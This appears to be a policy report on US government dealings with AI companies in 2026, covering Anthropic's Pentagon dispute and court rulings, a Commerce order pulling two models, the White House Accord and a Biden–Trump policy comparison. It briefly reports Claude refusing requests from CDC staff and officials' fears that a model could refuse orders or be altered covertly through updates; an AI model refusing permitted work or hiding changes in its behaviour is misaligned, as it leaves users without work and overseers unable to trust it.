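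Ball objects to the focus on AI companies. In Ball's view, capture need not be corrupt, and AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. Any of these could press a new AI regulator to protect them from competition. The news executives at the Senate hearings may have had a fair complaint about copyright, but they too had money at stake. Most of the studies described here would not have detected such a group's success, because they examined only the influence of technology companies. Researchers could avoid this by following a single rule from first draft to final text and recording every group that asked for a change, whether or not it got one.

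## Cases of cooperation and coercion between Washington and AI companies

Researchers who study influence seldom learn what a company and an agency each wanted before a decision. The conflicts of 2026 are better documented because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts, and the lawsuits made emails, memos and sworn statements public.

People interpret these conflicts in three ways. Some take Anthropic's refusal to obey as proof that AI companies are independent of the state. If they are, a company would be able to refuse a demand and keep its business. Others see the punishment that followed as reverse capture, in which the state controls the company. A company under such control would give up a position it held before the threat. Still others point out that OpenAI won military work while Anthropic lost it, and conclude that officials favour some companies over their rivals. If so, officials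 would treat rivals differently even when they behave alike.

### From a ban on military work to Pentagon contracts

The companies moved towards military work before anyone threatened them. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. A month later OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on anti-drone defences. Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

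Most of these changes came while Biden was president, so pressure from the Trump administration can't explain them. They fit the theory of a digital-military-industrial complex, but also the simpler explanation that the companies had a new product and the Pentagon is a very large customer.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. By then Anthropic was well established in government, having received a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 it agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

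Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it could enforce these two limits only as contract terms. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

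### Two limits and a deadline

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits.

Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He considered Claude too unreliable to use in combat without human control, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that Congress had written the existing laws before AI changed what was possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

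The Pentagon held that the law and officials accountable to the president should set limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not add its own. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

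If the Pentagon had no such plans, the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide in a future case. Michael later stated under oath that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call, and Anthropic could reasonably doubt that "lawful" was a sufficient limit if the law had not caught up with the technology.

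Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needs it.

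Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a revised contract.

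Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work, accepting the wording on lawful purposes. Sam Altman said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force, and that the contract reflected them. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The companies seem to have wanted similar limits, but OpenAI was willing to rely on current law, government policy and its own technical controls, while Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use.

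### The government's security case

Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to Anthropic's demands in the negotiations and to its statements in the press.

On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the one in Venezuela, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The question added to Michael's doubts, and he wrote that it made him wonder whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working.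 Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Part of Michael's case failed in the litigation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was updates, because Anthropic could train its moral and political judgements into the next version without telling anyone.

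This later argument is stronger. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, tests can miss a hidden tendency, and the military can't keep using old versions for ever. People could die if a model refused an instruction during an operation. Claude had already refused requests from government users, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new version before approving it.

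The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but it singled out Anthropic because officials could not trust the company. One could argue that a company with strong convictions is more likely to build them into its models, but also that one that states its limits openly and offers to leave is unlikely to commit sabotage. Officials had more reason to worry about an open refusal at a bad moment than about secret sabotage, and they could have avoided that risk by buying from another company.

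The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, made the argument from democracy. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it could not expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, but a weaker one for stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude, as Trump's order did.

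### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, that Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Challenges under one of them must go directly to that court, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

| | Section 3252 (enacted after a 2010 review of military supply chains) | Section 4713 (2018 law on federal purchasing) |
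|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November | Designation struck down | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

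Lin had suspended the California designation in March, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In August she ruled that all three were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, and that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company.

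Much of Lin's reasoning about motive rests on the order of events. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and raised no security concern. The first mention of a supply chain risk came after the dispute reached the newspapers, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also cited Michael's email of 4 March, sent two days after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin rejected this but stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

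The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, because Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested, and the argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure that Claude would work when they needed it. The majority also held that Congress had not required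 a bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. It held that Hegseth did not have to study every use of Claude before breaking with the company completely. Even if he should have warned Anthropic first, the company had since seen his evidence, answered it and lost its request for reconsideration. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supports AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary, rather than the courts, must balance the risks.

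Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms in the law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Bot Mutiny reports that she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

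Her reading seems more persuasive as a limit on power. Nearly all commercial software restricts its users in some way. A program that stops working when its licence expires also denies its function to the user. If the supplier's motive is irrelevant, little except the secretary's judgement separates an ordinary product restriction from a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that members of Congress described a different kind of threat when they passed the law. The majority's best answer is that Congress chose "any person" in 2018 after writing "adversary" in the earlier law, so it presumably wanted a broader power.

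The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts differ more seriously over why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it was responding to a refused contract term. Officials could have had both motives, since Hegseth's posts attacked both Anthropic's terms of service and its "sanctimonious rhetoric".

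The judges did not split strictly along party lines. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and gives an American company less protection than courts have given alleged foreign terrorist groups. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

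### Who gave way to whom

Anthropic kept its two limits through the ultimatum, the designation and months of litigation, which is good evidence that it is not an arm of the state. But the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic kept many of its other customers partly because Judge Lin stopped the wider ban within a month. A company with less money, or one whose case went to a slower judge, might have had to give in.

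The size of the threatened losses helps distinguish coercion from an ordinary commercial dispute. By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic risked losing a contract worth at most $100 million a year. By its own unrebutted estimate, the full set of government measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the contract's annual value. Most of the pressure therefore came from Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from companies that also sell to the military, the measure that went furthest beyond a customer's right to shop elsewhere.

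The government tried to coerce Anthropic, but coercion counts as reverse capture only if it succeeds. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions during ordinary bargaining, and it conceded nothing further on the two limits after the ultimatum.

The effect on other companies is harder to measure. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI's acceptance of the Pentagon's terms is weak evidence of intimidation, because OpenAI had opened its models to the military two years earlier and had not publicly insisted on Anthropic's contract language. A supplier that planned to ask for limits but decided against it after seeing what happened to Anthropic would be better evidence. Outsiders would rarely hear of such a decision, so reverse capture may be more common than is publicly known.

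The government also still needed Anthropic. Officials gave themselves up to six months to stop using Claude. In April, after Anthropic showed agencies its new model, Mythos, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Lin took this as evidence that officials didn't believe their own warnings. A less damning explanation is that agencies had different needs, and the Pentagon's leaders spoke only for the Pentagon.

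In a leaked memo, Amodei blamed favouritism. He wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, because it favoured AI regulation and because it had kept to its limits. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which makes political hostility plausible. But the Pentagon asked its suppliers for the same clause, which OpenAI accepted and Anthropic refused. Hegseth said no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns. To show favouritism, we would need another company that refused the clause and went unpunished, and none is known.

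Others in the industry supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Industry Trade Associations (2026), a group that included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also filed a brief for the company. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, signed another brief supporting Anthropic a few months before he joined OpenAI. Many people in the industry apparently saw Anthropic's exclusion as a threat to every supplier, and were willing to oppose an administration their companies otherwise cooperated with.

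### Two models taken offline

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the government access to their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

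The order applied to foreigners living in the United States as well as abroad. An online service can't easily verify every user's nationality, which is probably why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after agreeing to work with the government on safety protocols.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. Anthropic answered that these weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

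The security concern is serious. Safety controls are the main barrier between a very capable model and a user who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon, so a reliable way to bypass them matters more as models improve. Officials might also have good reason to act fast and keep the details secret, because publishing a weakness helps people exploit it. But secrecy makes the decision hard to judge, because outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that other models had the same flaws. If the claim was right, the government should have restricted those models too.

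The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often notified makers of chips and chipmaking equipment by letter, usually about particular customers in China.

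Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order "unprecedented". The department had never restricted access to these models before, and it now barred every foreign national rather than a named buyer. The government could argue that a model that helps weapons makers is dangerous in the hands of any foreign user, and that online access involves no shipment to stop at a border. That argument would require evidence that the models could give such help, and the government published none. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court has ruled on the argument.

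The episode is the clearest case of a frontier AI company obeying the state, because Anthropic withdrew products it wanted to sell on a government order. Whether that amounts to reverse capture depends on the order's purpose. If Commerce was dealing with a real danger, the order was similar to a safety agency's drug recall, which we call regulation, although Commerce used an odd legal tool and gave no public explanation. If it was continuing the Pentagon's quarrel, it was using safety as a pretext. Just Security notes that the earlier designation led some people to suspect this, but it remains only a suspicion.

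OpenAI's experience makes simple favouritism less likely. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next major model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. That request was milder than the order Anthropic received, but the difference may reflect timing as much as politics, because it is easier to ask a company to delay a wide release than to pull a model that customers already use.

| Decision in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | What else could explain a difference |
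|---|---|---|---|
| Military terms of use | Refused, and the Pentagon excluded it | Accepted, and supplied classified systems | The companies gave different answers |
| Release of new models | Withdrew two models after an order | Limited GPT-5.6 after a request | Anthropic's models were already on sale, and officials knew of reported weaknesses |
| White House Accord | Took part | Took part | No difference |

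Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, whatever the June order said. A company that releases a model without government approval knows that officials may force it to withdraw the model. The rules are hard to learn, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

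Two of the largest AI companies have so far borne the burden of this system, although under Stigler's theory established companies should gain from licensing. Neither publicly asked for a system like this one. OpenAI did call for licences in 2023, but with published standards and an agency to apply them. Secret and improvised rules give officials more discretion than companies usually want them to have. Just Security suggests that the government may have little alternative to such one-off orders unless it accepts broader safety regulation, which this administration has resisted.

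The June order on foreign access is also hard to explain if the industry as a whole had captured Trump's AI policy. After promising for over a year not to interfere with the companies, the administration used emergency-style powers against the best products of Anthropic, a leading American developer. Anthropic's rivals could in theory have captured the policy, but to support that claim someone would have to show that a rival asked for the order, and no one has.

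### One accord for six companies

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Trump and other AI companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term, but he did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.

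The commitments became more specific on 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) would each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

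The six competing firms that now share a programme with the president had several possible reasons to sign the Accord, though a critic could see it as proof that company and state have merged. After June they knew that the Commerce Department could take a model offline, so a voluntary promise may have looked like an easy way to avoid another order. They may also have hoped to show Congress that it didn't need to pass a law, a tactic that Yew and Judge compare to a controlled burn. Or they may have thought that audits were a good idea. Anthropic had already called publicly for independent evaluation of models in July.

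Nvidia's main business is chips, so its reasons probably differ from those of the other five companies. All six had the same deadlines, which is evidence against favouritism, at least in this programme.

The Accord's value as a check on the companies will depend on details such as who chooses the auditors, what they may see and whom they must tell if they find a problem. A company that picks and pays its own auditor has some control over the result, as accounting scandals have shown. The first useful test will come when a company misses a deadline or gets a bad audit report. If the company faces no consequences, the Accord will look more like deregulatory capture, whereas if the government responds with another secret order, the Accord will hardly have been voluntary.

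### A lawsuit over slowing down

Eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI business. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

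American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. If four bakeries agreed to stop improving their bread, their customers would have a complaint. But a court needs evidence of an agreement. Companies don't break the law merely by saying similar things in public or independently reaching the same decision. The subscribers will therefore probably need evidence beyond speeches, such as private messages in which the companies exchanged promises.

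The companies' leaders disagreed on how to handle the legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Amodei's request suggests that he saw the antitrust laws as a serious limit on what Anthropic could do with its rivals. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts on the question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

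The lawsuit fits poorly with the claim that companies and government act as one. It accuses the companies of acting together to slow AI down, whereas critics of capture usually accuse them of getting the government to remove obstacles to speed. Both accusations could be true if companies want few rules from the state and some restraint from one another. A waiver would bring the state into that arrangement by allowing competitors to coordinate in ways the law otherwise forbids. Whether that served the public would depend on what they agreed to do, since a shared limit on testing dangerous capabilities is very different from a shared decision to delay cheaper products.

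The Accord does not necessarily protect the companies from such claims. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that encouragement from officials does not make an agreement between competitors lawful if Congress has not authorised it. A company that hires an auditor to keep a promise to the White House runs fairly little legal risk, since hiring one restricts nobody's output. The risk would be much greater if a company promised the president and its rivals that it would hold back a more capable model.

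## AI policy under Biden and Trump compared

If the parties were interchangeable on AI, policy should have changed little when Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. That transition is the closest thing to an experiment on the uniparty claim, but it is flawed. AI improved so much between 2023 and 2026 that a second Biden administration might also have changed course, and rivalry with China could keep a policy in place whichever party governs.

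Observers disagree about how much AI policy differs between the Biden and Trump administrations. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a summary by the law firm Bracewell, calls their approaches "notably divergent". But in May 2024, the foreign policy think tank FPRI found "substantial and surprising overlap" between Trump's first term and Biden's presidency. Each description fits only some of the policies.

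### Reporting duties for the largest models

Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to tell the Commerce Department about three things:

- any plan to train a "dual-use foundation model", and how they would protect the training from attack
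- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

The definition covered models that could automate cyberattacks, evade human control or help amateurs make biological weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards.

Until Commerce wrote better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The government would therefore know about any cluster that could train a model of that size within a month.

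Commerce collected reports from developers in 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). This was a clear reversal, because nothing replaced the reporting duty for more than a year.

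### The testing body and the government's own AI

Under Trump, the AI Safety Institute continued as CAISI, without "safety" in its name. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had also agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Under Biden, the institute had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

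The institute's funding hardly changed either. A 2024 spending bill provided up to $10 million to set it up, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. AFPI, the think tank close to Trump, complained that this was too little compared with what other countries spend. It is good evidence of continuity that Trump's allies want more money for an institute Biden created. However, the institute's work became more focused on national security, particularly cyberattacks.

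Rules for the government's own use of AI also survived in part. Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, kept a chief AI officer in each agency and extra safeguards for high-impact uses, such as deciding who receives benefits. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* calls this an "unheralded" continuity from Trump's first term through Biden's presidency to Trump's second. But Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) find in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* that the purpose changed, since Trump's officials care most about getting agencies to adopt AI faster.

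### Civil rights, consumers and competition

Biden's order told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring, and it asked for guidance on tenant-screening software. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally. Hiring software can easily cause that kind of harm because it can learn a bias from past decisions even if no programmer wrote one into it. Trump's instruction was another reversal, but it matters more to employers and job applicants than to frontier AI companies.

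For developers that sell to the government, Trump also replaced one set of political expectations with another. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which he contrasted with "woke AI".

Consumer protection changed less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept suing companies that made false claims about their AI products, as it had under Biden. In September 2025 it also demanded information from OpenAI, Meta, Google and others about the effects of companion chatbots on children. But the AI Action Plan, Trump's main statement of AI policy, called for a review of the FTC investigations begun under Biden, as Common Wealth points out. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a Biden-era order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

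The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, during Trump's first term, and the FTC sued Meta two months later. Biden's officials continued both cases and brought new ones against Amazon and Apple. These dates don't fit well with Common Wealth's argument that antitrust lawsuits opened under Biden ended just when the technology companies most needed government support.

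Trump's second administration took Meta to trial, but a federal judge ruled that Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had not broken the law. It also asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the judge refused. In both cases, the leniency came from judges, not the administration. Trump's Justice Department did make one concession that mattered for AI when, in March 2025, it dropped a Biden-era demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

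### Chips for the world and for China

Export controls on advanced chips have grown under both presidents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a trend since October 2022 towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The largest expansion was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office.

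The rule divided the world into three groups, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* explains. It barred China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries from buying advanced chips, capped sales to about 120 countries, and exempted 18 allies. The basic cap was roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, although approved data centre operators could exceed it. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models.

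In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as its main reasons that the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by making them "second-tier". It also includes new warnings against using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei and against letting American chips train Chinese models.

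Companies had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, so its withdrawal is consistent with capture. But American partners and allies had protested too, and any capture would have gone against the wishes of at least one frontier AI company, Anthropic, which wanted strong chip controls.

The rule then stayed on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months. Commerce had announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, in effect releasing a whole industry from a legal duty. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that this decision was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

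Policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. It relented in July. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip.

Officials used to review sales of advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that they would normally refuse. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they judge each application on its merits. The rule covers chips with a processing score below 21,000, while Biden's 2023 controls started at 4,800. Sellers must certify that exports won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. A seller can ship at most half as many of a given chip to China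 as it has shipped to American customers, so a company that had sold a million H200s at home could sell 500,000 to China.

The government also took a share of the proceeds. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of similar chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the duty applies to them.

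*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by August 2026. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter and then stopped, even though it still had American approval. If the duty applied to the full sale price, the government would have collected about $600 million. The halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing deal between Washington and Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

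In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls again. Its new rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule but added licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that buyers would pass the chips on to China. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

The new rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the timing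 to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier.

The November rule fits poorly with Lee's argument that the White House ignores the danger from China whenever American companies want to sell there, because it restricts Nvidia's customers and loses cloud companies Chinese business. But the exemption for American-owned buyers is what the theory of state platform capitalism would predict.

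### Data centres, power and public land

Both presidents offered federal land for AI data centres. In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites that private companies could lease. Developers would have had to meet labour standards and pay for new clean power to match their needs.

Trump left that order in place for six months, during which his Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. In July 2025 he replaced it with an order that kept the offer of land but dropped the clean power requirement. The new order also exempted more projects from lengthy environmental reviews. To qualify, a project generally needs at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand, which favours large companies.

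Biden and Trump differed more on energy than on land. Trump promoted coal and gas as power sources for AI, whereas Biden had tried to tie data centres to clean energy. Both supported nuclear power and used federal loans to reopen closed reactors, Biden at Palisades in Michigan and Trump at Three Mile Island. Either government would have helped a company that mainly wanted land and electricity, but Trump's asked for less in return. Urwin (2026) warned in *A Year Into Trump's Return, His AI Vision Is Coming Into Focus* that the expansion could provoke a backlash against AI, and one did appear in the midterm elections.

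### Military adoption and the AI Action Plan

Biden's Pentagon was already buying heavily from technology companies. In December 2022 it gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In October 2024 Biden told national security agencies to adopt frontier AI faster, but banned some uses, such as removing human control over nuclear launches. Trump's officials wanted the same technology with fewer conditions, as Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" showed. Common Wealth quotes the Action Plan's call for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI".

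The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Rostoum concludes in *US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation* that the plan gave the big technology companies "nearly everything" they wanted, including deregulation and help with exports. Rostoum wrote this as a Google-sponsored policy fellow, so it is unlikely to be a hostile reading.

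But the plan also recommended checking the location of advanced chips to find out whether they had reached China, an idea Nvidia resisted. Whitford (2025), writing for the news service MLex, saw "a certain continuity" with Biden in the plan's proposals to study and test advanced models. The plan kept the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power. Congress commissioned its design in Trump's first term, Biden launched a pilot, and Trump's second administration proposed to build on it.

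### What the comparison adds up to

The verdicts in this table compare Biden's policy when he left office with Trump's as of late 2026. They leave out state laws, which need a separate comparison.

| Issue | Biden | Trump's second term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on large models | Legal duty above a published threshold | Duty revoked, with a different kind of review from 2026 | Reversed |
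| Federal testing body | AI Safety Institute | Same body, renamed CAISI and focused on security | Continued |
| Research computing | Pilot programme | Plan to build on the pilot | Continued |
| Government's own use of AI | Safeguards and chief AI officers | Both kept, with more pressure to adopt AI | Changed in degree |
| Civil rights enforcement | Guidance on biased hiring and tenant screening | Low priority for unintended discrimination | Reversed |
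| Consumer protection | Cases against deceptive AI products | Some cases continued and others reopened | Changed in degree |
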